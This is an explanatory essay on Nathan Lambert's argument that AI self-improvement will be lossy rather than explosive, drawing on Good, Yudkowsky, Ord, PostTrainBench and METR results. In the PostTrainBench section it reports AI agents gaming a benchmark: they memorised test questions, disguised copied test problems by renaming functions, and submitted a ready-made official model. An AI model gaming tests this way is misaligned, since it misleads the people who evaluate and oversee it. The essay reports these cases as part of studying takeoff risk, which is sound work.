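# Nathan Lambert's case that AI self-improvement is real but lossy and will not cause a fast takeoff

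## What is lossy self-improvement, and what is it an alternative to?

Lossy self-improvement (LSI) is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's name for how he thinks AI will develop. He expects AI systems to take over more and more of the work of building their successors and to speed it up, but he thinks friction will waste so much of the gain that progress stays closer to linear than explosive. The alternative is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. People who expect RSI at full strength often also expect a fast takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Lambert thinks this takeoff won't happen.

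Lambert trains open language models, which anyone can download and run, and writes the newsletter Interconnects, where he published *Lossy self-improvement* on 22 March 2026. He was then at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. An interviewer for ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* had earlier introduced him as a computer science PhD who trained models there. He apparently left around the start of June, judging by the "Farewell Ai2" episode in Play Podcasts' *Interconnects* listing. By 30 November, he was writing about his new non-profit, Trillium Labs, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026). *Lossy self-improvement* is sometimes dated to September because it circulated again that month and Lambert restated its argument in *Where I stand on RSI* (19 September 2026).

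### How people build a language model

Lambert's frictions concern particular steps in building a model, the first of which is pretraining. The model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next fragment, while engineers track its average error, called the loss. The loss falls in regular patterns, known as scaling laws, as the model, the data and the computing power grow. But each further improvement of the same size multiplies the computing bill.

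A freshly pretrained model can continue any text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it useful. Developers show it good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. In his earlier essay *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert calls the usual practice messy. Teams train a string of intermediate versions, sometimes merge several, and add new abilities gradually. They can easily break something along the way, and Lambert's example is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Post-training used to be a fairly light finishing step, but over about 18 months it became what Lambert now describes as the main driver of progress in frontier models.

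Researchers run experiments around both stages. Before a large training run, they try ideas on small models, such as a different mix of data or a changed architecture. Someone then has to decide which small result to trust at full scale. Lambert treats the rate and scale of experimentation as the basic unit of progress in AI. When he says that models now improve themselves, he means that they write the code, tune the settings and run some of the tests for the next model, not that they change themselves during a conversation. This work happens inside a company where people choose the goals and pay for the computers.

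### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's seed AI

The older, more dramatic idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a line that Vernor Vinge quoted in *The coming technological singularity*. Good's argument establishes that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or whether the next design would be easier or harder.

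Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Lambert quotes two of Yudkowsky's later texts. Yudkowsky wrote the older one, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, in 2002. Lambert dates it to 2007, when it appeared as a book chapter, but Yudkowsky had already said in a 2006 mailing-list reply that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote it.

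The chapter introduces "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Yudkowsky distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong self-improvement, in which the gains raise the intelligence of the system that produces them. He counts human culture as weak self-improvement because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but doesn't change the brains doing the work.

The chapter is cautious about the early stages, which may surprise readers who know Yudkowsky mainly for predicting sudden explosions. A young seed AI would have to work on "small parts of itself with simple and clear-cut performance metrics", which the programmers would supply. Yudkowsky also lists stages in the balance between human and machine work. In one of them, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the job, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all of the progress. Lambert thinks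 2026 looks much like this. They disagree about what comes next, since Lambert expects to stay near that stage for years and sees no obvious way out of it.

The other text is a blog post, Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). He describes recursion as what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, whereas people today usually mean months or years. He illustrated the mechanism with a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received a total of $10, then $20, then $30 as the years pass, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth.

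Yudkowsky thought a process that improves itself should either stall or explode. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) stalls because it can speed itself up only once. EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled too. He thought steady growth at a pace humans could follow was very unlikely, because it would require an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns.

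Lambert's forecast falls in that gap. It conflicts with Yudkowsky's view less than it looks, though, because Yudkowsky had in mind a program improving itself without outside help. Today's models are developed by an industry that adds chips, money and human researchers every year, so progress can be steady even if each model does little to improve the next.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's regular opponent, had also raised doubts like Lambert's in the same debate. *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010) mocked the idea of an intelligence explosion by imagining a theory of cities so deep that whoever found it could build a city worth trillions and conquer the world. Hanson wrote that nobody fears this because cities work well through getting lots of details right, and he thought minds were the same. The analogy proves little by itself, but Lambert, who builds models, describes that work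 in similar terms, as having many interacting parts and few clean shortcuts.

### Straight lines, explosions and S-curves

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one time step. The columns show three ways it could continue. The linear column gains 1 per step, the exponential column doubles, and the S-shaped column almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped |
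|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

The S-shaped numbers come from the logistic equation, which Ord gives in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

The first term is ordinary exponential growth. The second is a drag on that growth, and K is the ceiling. When K is 100, the drag cancels one hundredth of the growth at A = 1, which is too little to notice, and half of it at A = 50. So the exponential and the S-curve are nearly the same for the first three steps, and the noise in any real measure of AI progress would make them impossible to tell apart. By step 10, the exponential is eleven times as high as the S-curve.

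Lambert writes, "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A sigmoid is an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. He thinks the field has been through this more than once. In 2023, GPT-4 felt like magic because of its size. By 2025, reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, had made rapid gains in mathematics and coding. He attributes the current surge to refining the whole workflow with AI help while training compute keeps growing, and he expects it to flatten like the others.

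The early numbers don't favour Lambert either. If nobody can tell the curves apart at step 3, nobody can tell at that point that growth will soon slow. Ord accepts that something will eventually stop any explosive process, but adds that the plateau may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling would still include a fast takeoff. To argue for a low ceiling, Lambert needs reasons specific to AI research, and he offers his three frictions as those reasons.

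Lambert expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but he doesn't say on what scale. Counting doublings instead of the quantity itself turns the exponential column in the table into 0, 1, 2, 3, which is a straight line. Intelligence is hard enough to measure that recent modelling work, as Ord notes, has often tracked computational efficiency instead. In the same year, one observer could see efficiency double on schedule while another saw a steady climb on some index of ability.

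### The three conditions, and what Lambert puts in their place

Lambert sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The loop must be closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing further models. It must amplify itself, with the next models bringing bigger improvements than the current ones. And it must keep running without losing efficiency, since added friction would turn the exponential into an early S-curve. Lambert instead expects lossy self-improvement, in which models become central to AI development but "friction breaks down all the core assumptions of RSI". He described the same expectation in September, when he wrote that AI help works more like a tool for sustaining progress while scaling gets exponentially more expensive.

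Ord uses the term "RSI" broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that usage, LSI is a kind of RSI rather than an alternative to it. The important dispute is whether self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion.

The efficiency condition is stricter than an explosion requires. A parable in another 2008 post, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrates this. A friend with a salary of $100,000 buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His total earnings now grow by $100,500 a year, which is slightly faster but still linear. Later the friend considers putting $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvesting 80 percent of the interest. The money would still grow exponentially, at 4 percent a year instead of 5, and would double in about 18 years instead of 14.

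So a loop can be lossy and explode anyway, just more slowly. For Lambert's forecast to come out right, the contributions of AI must resemble the single bond, each one lifting the pace by a fixed amount, or else the losses must grow as the loop grows. He asserts both. Better infrastructure, he writes, brings fixed improvements in how fast and at what scale a laboratory can experiment, and loss and repetition increase with the compute and agents that people throw at a problem. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

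His reasons are the three frictions. First, agents are good at improving a single measure, such as the loss, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. Second, adding more agents in parallel helps less and less, because similar models propose similar solutions and progress is still limited by the intuition of a few people and the time it takes to run experiments. Third, companies must ration computing power among research bets and paying customers, and humans decide who gets it, though in March Lambert rated this a minor brake on its own.

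Lambert concedes a lot about AI progress, which summaries that call him an AI sceptic leave out. He writes that engineering "is becoming automated today". He expects basic model research to follow, with AI assistants taking over configurations and settings, then architecture decisions. He foresees "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and a year or more of rapid progress at the leading laboratories. He allows that AI could soon meet the popular definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, although he expects its uneven abilities to make it an awkward fit for human jobs. In the comments at Interconnects, he told a reader that by his own definition AGI is already here.

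This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement with people who expect an explosion. Lambert accepts that AI will automate engineering and routine research. He doubts the next step, where AI would have to coordinate thousands of agents or discover the next paradigm, an advance comparable to the move to reasoning models. He sees no simple path of scaling that leads there. He is judging from what he can foresee with current methods, and he describes his view as a "worry" rather than something he knows.

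### The April 2025 forerunner

Lambert had made a version of the case eleven months earlier in *State of play of AI progress (and related brakes on an intelligence explosion)*, published on 30 April 2025 in response to AI 2027. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, coding agents mature into research agents and speed up AI research many times over within a few years. Lambert called that very unlikely, but said his real target was the wider conversation about AGI.

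Much of the essay is about how to interpret benchmark charts. Lambert attributes sudden jumps from near zero to near perfect scores to what laboratories choose to work on. They don't train on the test questions, but they treat popular benchmarks as goals and pay anything from thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to the test. This is a useful explanation from someone who does the work, and it undercuts one kind of evidence for an intelligence explosion. It doesn't count against the mechanism that would drive such an explosion, which could start up later whatever the benchmarks of 2025 were measuring.

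The later essay builds on Lambert's earlier argument that research progress depends heavily on exploring data and building intuitions. While working on Tülu 3, an open post-training project, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model at mathematics and reasoning, which nobody had aimed for. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that agents chasing a narrow score would make such discoveries. He also quotes the "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, and he quotes it again in 2026.

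Lambert's tone changed between the two essays. He has moved towards his opponents on what AI can do, but has kept his conclusion about takeoff. In 2025 he thought one could argue that research was slowing down, and he predicted that no AI would be intelligent enough to cause seismic shifts in particular domains. By September 2026 he agreed with a group of researchers that current methods don't generalise magically to harder problems in most fields, but that mathematics is an exception, which is a large one to the prediction he had made 17 months before.

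The best-known reply to Lambert is a long comment under the April 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks a rapid software-driven intelligence explosion is likely. He objected mainly that AI 2027 assumes AI that can do the whole of a top researcher's job. Some of his points also apply to *Lossy self-improvement*, which came later, but he wasn't responding to Lambert's argument about running many agents in parallel, which Lambert didn't make until 2026.

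### Is "lossy" the right word?

Some of Lambert's readers disliked the name, and one called it a misnomer in the comments at Interconnects. From the title, this reader had expected an argument that self-improvement makes a model better at one thing but worse at others, which would be a loss in the ordinary sense. The essay mostly describes structural bottlenecks. Lambert replied that he had spent a while looking for a better name, and that the idea needs a term or "it won't catch on as a story people tell". The reader accepted this.

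Another commenter objected that "lossy" already has a meaning in information theory. Lossy compression permanently removes some data, as when saving a photograph as a JPEG discards some of its detail. The commenter thought the word would better suit models that deteriorate when trained on AI-generated text.

The first reader is mostly right, though the plain sense of "lossy" does fit one passage. Lambert says there that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other tasks. Elsewhere the essay is about limits on what extra labour can achieve. "Lossy" suggests a steady loss, which would still allow exponential growth, as with the saver who reinvests 80 percent. But Lambert's conclusion depends on a bottleneck that extra AI labour can't widen, which would make growth slower than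 exponential.

A third reader asked whether the friction is structural or will erode as models get better at splitting research into parts and running them in parallel. In his essay, Lambert treats company politics as a permanent source of friction, because humans will always sit above the models and decide who gets the computers. As for the limits on agents themselves, he predicts that AI systems directing other agents will soon have the same trouble as a person trying to think up 300 useful tasks a day.

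## Can agents that optimise a single measure build a better general model?

The first friction Lambert describes in his Interconnects essay is that improving a leading model, he argues, takes a very different skill from improving a single score. He expects agents to be useful this year at research tasks where one number defines success, such as lowering a model's test loss (its loss on text outside its training data). But a leading model has to get better at coding, mathematics, following instructions and much else without getting worse at any of them.

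Lambert could be wrong if progress on a single measure carries over to the whole model, or if agents learn to optimise many measures at once.

### Why a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model

Scaling laws predict how far the loss will fall, but Lambert points out that they don't predict whether anyone will get more value from the model. The loss is an average over an enormous number of text fragments, most of which have nothing to do with what a given user wants. A model could lower its loss by getting better at predicting sports reports and legal boilerplate without becoming more useful to someone fixing a bug.

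A model can also know a lot and still be nearly useless. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated freshly pretrained models on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Guessing would score 25 percent, but the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5 percent. Models at this stage often fail because they answer in the wrong format, not because they lack the knowledge. Post-training fixes this, but the loss alone would not reveal the problem.

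In post-training, the measure and the goal are closer together, since most reinforcement-learning tasks can double as tests. Lambert still doubts that the gains generalise. He sees a big leap from getting better at some tasks to getting better at designing experiments and building models. He compares this with writing quality, which he thinks has mostly levelled off because readers' preferences conflict. Nobody has yet observed AI research levelling off, but he expects it to do so, though at a much higher point, because the search space and the target are too wide.

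Lambert's claim that the last 1 to 3 percent of performance accounts for over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training also applies here. If he is right, an agent could take a model 97 percent of the way to the best available, and produce impressive benchmark results, while dealing with less than a tenth of the difficulty. The claim is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and Lambert doesn't say how he would measure either the performance or the challenge.

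Current practice at the frontier makes the job look a bit more divisible than this. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe that spread this year. A laboratory first trains several specialist models, each with reinforcement learning in one domain, then trains a single student model with the specialists as its teachers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method, and DeepSeek V4 uses it too. Other developers work in sequence. Interconnects lists GLM-5 as going through reasoning, then agentic, then general reinforcement learning, with distillation across the stages. The specialist recipe splits one broad problem into several narrow ones, which suit agents well, and a merging step, where most of the friction Lambert describes may turn out to be.

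### Karpathy's autoresearch

Lambert's example of a narrow success is autoresearch, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a program that trains a small language model, about the size of GPT-2, on one Nvidia H100 chip. The agent repeatedly edits the training code, trains the model for about five minutes, measures the loss on text not used in training, and keeps the edit only if the loss fell.

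Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the agent tried roughly 700 changes over about two days and found about 20 that worked together. These changes cut the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11 percent, or roughly half a percent each. Karpathy hadn't found them by hand, and he confirmed that they also improved nanochat, his small chat-model project.

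The edits were minor, and included new constants in the optimiser (the rule that updates the model after each batch of data), an extra multiplier in the attention layers and even a different random seed. A new seed only changes the random choices made in training, so there's little reason to expect a gain from it to carry over to another model. Karpathy didn't call any of this ground-breaking research, and he found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas. Still, 20 improvements in two days, in code that an expert had already worked on, is a useful result. Lambert doesn't dispute that, but has doubts about work where there is no single measure to optimise.

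### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench gives agents more freedom. Rank and colleagues provide a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, one H100, internet access and ten hours, but no training code or data. The agent has to find or write the data, choose a method, train the model and submit the result. It may not train on the test questions or substitute a different model. A full evaluation takes 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks.

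The table compares the best agent in the March paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with three baselines: the base models on their own, the base models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' own post-trained versions. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four models. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' post-training adds fewer points.

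| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Opus 4.6 agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
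| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the overall base score but got less than halfway to the official one. It scored 5.1 points higher than pasting a few worked examples into the prompt did, but that entire lead came from function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formed command for another program. On the other six benchmarks, up to ten hours of work by the agent did about as well as pasting in the examples, or worse.

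Agents sometimes beat the professionals at that narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89 percent, while Google's own version scores 67 percent. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was building a general assistant, whereas the agent trained for one benchmark. The score also covers only that benchmark, so a model would lose no points for getting worse at everything else. PostTrainBench therefore does not measure the part of post-training that Lambert considers hardest.

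The logs show a lot of competent, ordinary engineering. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write code. It chose a dataset of about 203,000 examples, and training timed out with 38 percent done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file that was stopping the model from loading, then trained again on 30,000. The coding score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent in 9 hours and 20 minutes, for $4.62 in model fees.

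Some agents cheated. When Rank and colleagues had an AI judge inspect the code and data of newly evaluated agents, it raised 23 flags for contamination with test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so the model would memorise them. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 flags in 84 runs, and in one case it disguised copied test problems by renaming the functions. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made official model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the cheating that the judge caught doesn't inflate the scores in the table. But it does show a problem with optimising a single measure, since the agents found ways to raise their scores without improving the model.

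Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and the conference version of the paper reports 27.9 percent for the best agent. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several teams have since improved results by giving agents more structure. One system keeps a tree of alternative datasets, and another separates planning, training and evaluation into explicit steps. RSI-Dojo generates many practice tasks so that developers can train a model to do post-training.

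Lambert predicted that progress on PostTrainBench would "very rapidly get distorted", and building systems for the benchmark is one way that could happen. But developers teach models most skills by giving them practice tasks, so the same effort could produce agents that are better at post-training. Even 27.9 percent is only a little over half the official score, which is too far from the last 1 to 3 percent of performance to confirm or refute Lambert's claim about where the difficulty lies.

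Ten hours on one chip is also very little compute. OpenRSI, an open research group, has previewed a larger benchmark with a post-training task that covers five domains and takes 20,864 H100-hours per run, about 2,000 times as much. Good results on that task would be much better evidence against Lambert, because the agent would have to make several abilities work together.

### Is AutoML a fair precedent?

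Lambert has seen automation of this kind disappoint before. While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, there was immense excitement about automated machine learning (AutoML), which researchers hoped would find better model designs and settings than people could. One technique, Bayesian optimisation, uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting to try. Lambert says the hype never changed his job.

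The agents in PostTrainBench behave a bit like AutoML, which searched for better values inside a framework that people had chosen. The agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and always as a second stage. Agents wrote as many as ten versions of a training script, but mostly changed the data and the settings.

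But AutoML couldn't have dealt with the missing configuration file. People had to define the options in advance, write the training program and repair whatever broke. Agents now do all of this themselves and can also search the web for data.

Lambert's own essay also weakens the comparison. AutoML never changed his job, but he writes that AI tools are already making researchers' jobs faster and more productive. In a talk this November, he even discussed which of his own projects would be nearly automatable. He still draws a more limited claim from AutoML, that language models won't take jobs from top researchers any time soon, but his experience as a student with an older technology is weak evidence for that.

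### Do agents run out of improvements?

Even with a single number to improve, agents might stop finding ways to improve it. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, picture this as a person and a robot picking apples. The robot picks low apples faster and more cheaply but can't reach the high ones. In their formula, λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples:

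$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-hH-aA} + (1-\lambda)e^{-hH}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the robot can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose the robot can reach 30 percent of the apples and, for the same money, finds those ten times as fast as a person (a = 1, h = 0.1). The table shows the share of apples picked when the whole budget goes to either the robot or people.

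| Budget | Agents only | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

Humans overtake the agents between 3 and 4. The best plan in this example is to spend about 1.35 on agents and the rest on people. The example also shows why a laboratory can't get twice the benefit by running the same agent twice, because the first run will already have made most of the easy improvements.

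In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of agents brings a one-off jump, and then progress returns to the rate humans can sustain. They estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work on a well-studied problem, though elsewhere in the same note they say about a month. They cite Lambert among those who had said AI was only picking low-hanging fruit, so their model makes his view precise but isn't independent evidence for it.

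The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that METR (2026) described in April, provides some evidence. Participants try to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Over 77 records, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, and AI systems contributed to four of the recent records.

In July, METR (2026) used the contest to estimate an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that another 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then started six long agent runs from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds.

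The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting because the models had been optimising for random variation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. Across the runs, the horizon ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's price for human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of roughly 1.2 percent. METR also thinks that only about 70 percent of the best models' contributions were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

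This was a favourable setting for agents, with one number to improve and a training run that takes under two minutes, but they still ran out of ideas after a few thousand dollars of spending. There were improvements left to find, because each human contribution since January 2025 has produced roughly the same proportional speed-up for roughly the same effort. So the agents seem to have stopped because of their own limits, as in the apple-picking model.

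The result may date quickly, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. The earlier Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 percent. A model that much better at exploring might also do better in the speedrun. METR tested agents working alone, and a researcher with an agent's help could do better than either alone. METR's estimate of human costs relies on those two interviews and an AI judge's guesses.

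The speedrun also produced a result that is awkward for Lambert's case. In October 2024, human research on the contest led to Muon, an optimiser that cut training time by 21 percent. The research aimed to improve a single number on a tiny model, yet developers have since adopted Muon for far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. That suggests a narrow measure needn't prevent broadly useful discoveries. Agents haven't yet made one like Muon in the speedrun, though. Their contributions have been much shallower, such as replacing slow loops with library calls for a gain of about 1.2 percent.

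Shallow improvements can also help when they save computing power. Google reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 percent. The apple-picking model is also compatible with an intelligence explosion. If there are enough easy improvements, each generation of agents could use them to build a successor capable of making harder ones.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

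Lambert could be right about general models and still be wrong about acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to optimise AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. For AI research to speed itself up, better algorithms only have to make models better at finding still better algorithms. In principle, AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while barely improving at running a warehouse or treating patients.

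Lambert's first friction is mainly a reason to doubt that narrow optimisation will produce a better general model. It rules out a narrow acceleration as well only if AI research itself is too broad for agents to optimise. Lambert believes it is, which is why he says models will saturate on research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case where models advance rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement that the loop needs.

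Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, instead assumes that AI research becomes fully automated, but still doesn't expect general superintelligence soon afterwards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs, unlike coding, leave behind descriptions of the work instead of a record of the work itself. To get that record for other jobs, companies would have to use AI in the real economy and collect the data. Models that improved themselves in an isolated data centre would keep scoring higher on tests without becoming much more capable in the outside world.

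There's some evidence for this in coding. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes. But Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. Automated researchers might also find a way for models to learn on the job, and the models would then need far less practice beforehand. Reed answers that the researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. That would be a serious obstacle in a sealed data centre, but AI companies already have customers who bring them real problems every day.

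### Can laboratories make research easy to check?

In the comments at Interconnects, a reader raised an objection to a central part of Lambert's argument. The reader argued that AI seems very good at tasks whose results are easy to check. If much of AI research can eventually take that form, laboratories could apply huge amounts of computing power and many agents to it without much friction.

A laboratory can combine many measures into one, so having many is not an obstacle by itself. It can run a new model through a hundred tests, average the scores and subtract points for anything that got worse. An agent could then improve the combined score the way autoresearch lowers the loss. Whether this works depends on how well that score reflects what people want from the model and how much each check costs.

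METR expects that some improvements to post-training and to running finished models will be cheap to check. But in pretraining, developers may not know how well a new algorithm works at full scale until they have spent millions of dollars, and until then they have only small trial runs to go on. In post-training, Lambert says, published research has barely explored how to design experiments for large-scale reinforcement learning. An agent could do very well on a small trial and still produce something that fails in the full-scale run.

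The nearest thing to an answer in the comments is a reply, apparently Lambert's, to a different commenter, who had argued that AI would overcome the complexity problem by creating its own useful training data. According to the reply, models are good at getting the most out of existing data but "quite awful" at making it. The commenter agreed that making data is hard, except in mathematics.

This answers part of the objection. Turning research into checkable tasks depends on someone creating good ones, and a model that creates poor tasks will train its successor poorly. But agents have shown some ability to make data for a known target. ANDES, one of the systems that improved PostTrainBench results, has agents generate training data and adjust it in response to diagnostic reports. Some of the cheating also took this skill, as when Opus 4.6 studied the function-calling questions its model had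 got wrong and wrote new training examples to correct those mistakes.

It's harder to create data that improves skills it wasn't designed to improve, like the instruction-following examples that unexpectedly improved Tülu 3's mathematics. PostTrainBench can't show whether agents can do this, because every run has a target and the score measures only that target.

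## Why might ten thousand agents not do the work of ten thousand researchers?

Lambert's second friction is that a laboratory running ten thousand copies of a useful research agent would get far less from them than from ten thousand researchers. In the Interconnects essay, he calls this the biggest problem for rapid improvement and thinks it will be nearly impossible to get so many agents to work on one problem. In his view, similar models propose similar solutions, people still have to supervise them, and the intuition of a few researchers limits the pace.

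Lambert describes a researcher who moves from writing code by hand to autocomplete and then to agents, gaining a lot each time. Running 3–4 agents on different parts of a problem is still a large gain. A few people can get more out of 30–40 agents. Hardly anyone could come up with 300–400 tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to hit the same limit.

This example is about human supervision, but agents can also waste effort duplicating each other's ideas or coordinating. A fix for one of these losses may not help with the others.

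### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the friction with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about splitting a job among many processors. Let p be the share of the job that N workers can do in parallel. The rest has to happen in sequence, so it takes equally long however many workers there are:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

If p is 0.9, ten agents do the job about 5.3 times as fast as one. Ten thousand do it just under 10 times as fast, and no number of agents can reach 10, because the sequential tenth still takes a tenth of the original time. The last column of the table shows the speedups if AI also makes that tenth three times as fast.

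| Agents | Speed-up | Speed-up with a faster sequential part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 17.9 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 28.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 29.9 |

The ceiling rises from 10 to 30. Whether the friction is fixed "or just today's bottleneck", as one reader at Interconnects put it, depends on what the sequential part is. If it's mostly someone reading results and choosing the next experiment, better models could speed it up and raise the ceiling with each generation. They would help less if it's mostly waiting for a training run to finish.

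Amdahl's law also overstates the speedup from adding agents, because it leaves out duplicated work and time spent communicating. With ten thousand agents, though, this hardly matters. If nine out of ten did nothing useful, the remaining thousand would still make the job 9.9 times as fast. So if Lambert is right that a few people's judgement limits the pace, duplication among the agents costs money but delays the work very little.

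### Do copies of a model have the same ideas?

Agents working separately often duplicate each other's work, at least on the obvious first steps. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which six agents tried to improve the same small language model without seeing each other's work. Within two experiments each, five of the six had found that halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates) improved the model. The group spent about a third of its budget on duplicate experiments. It also ended with a slightly worse model than the full, coordinated system did, although that system ran more experiments. The agents that got past the first step went in different directions, and their improvements were incompatible.

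Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that could see each other's recorded findings while working on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. One agent submitted a check for duplicate attributes. Two minutes later the other submitted nearly the same code, including a helper function with the same name. Within 13 minutes they had built a second feature twice as well. Neither duplicate improved the best score.

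The duplication can be much worse when models generate ideas in bulk. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which only about 5 percent of 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, or about 200, were not duplicates.

Using several different models may not make the agents' ideas much more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a range of open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. If each model had its own style and ideas, most of those answers should have come from the same model.

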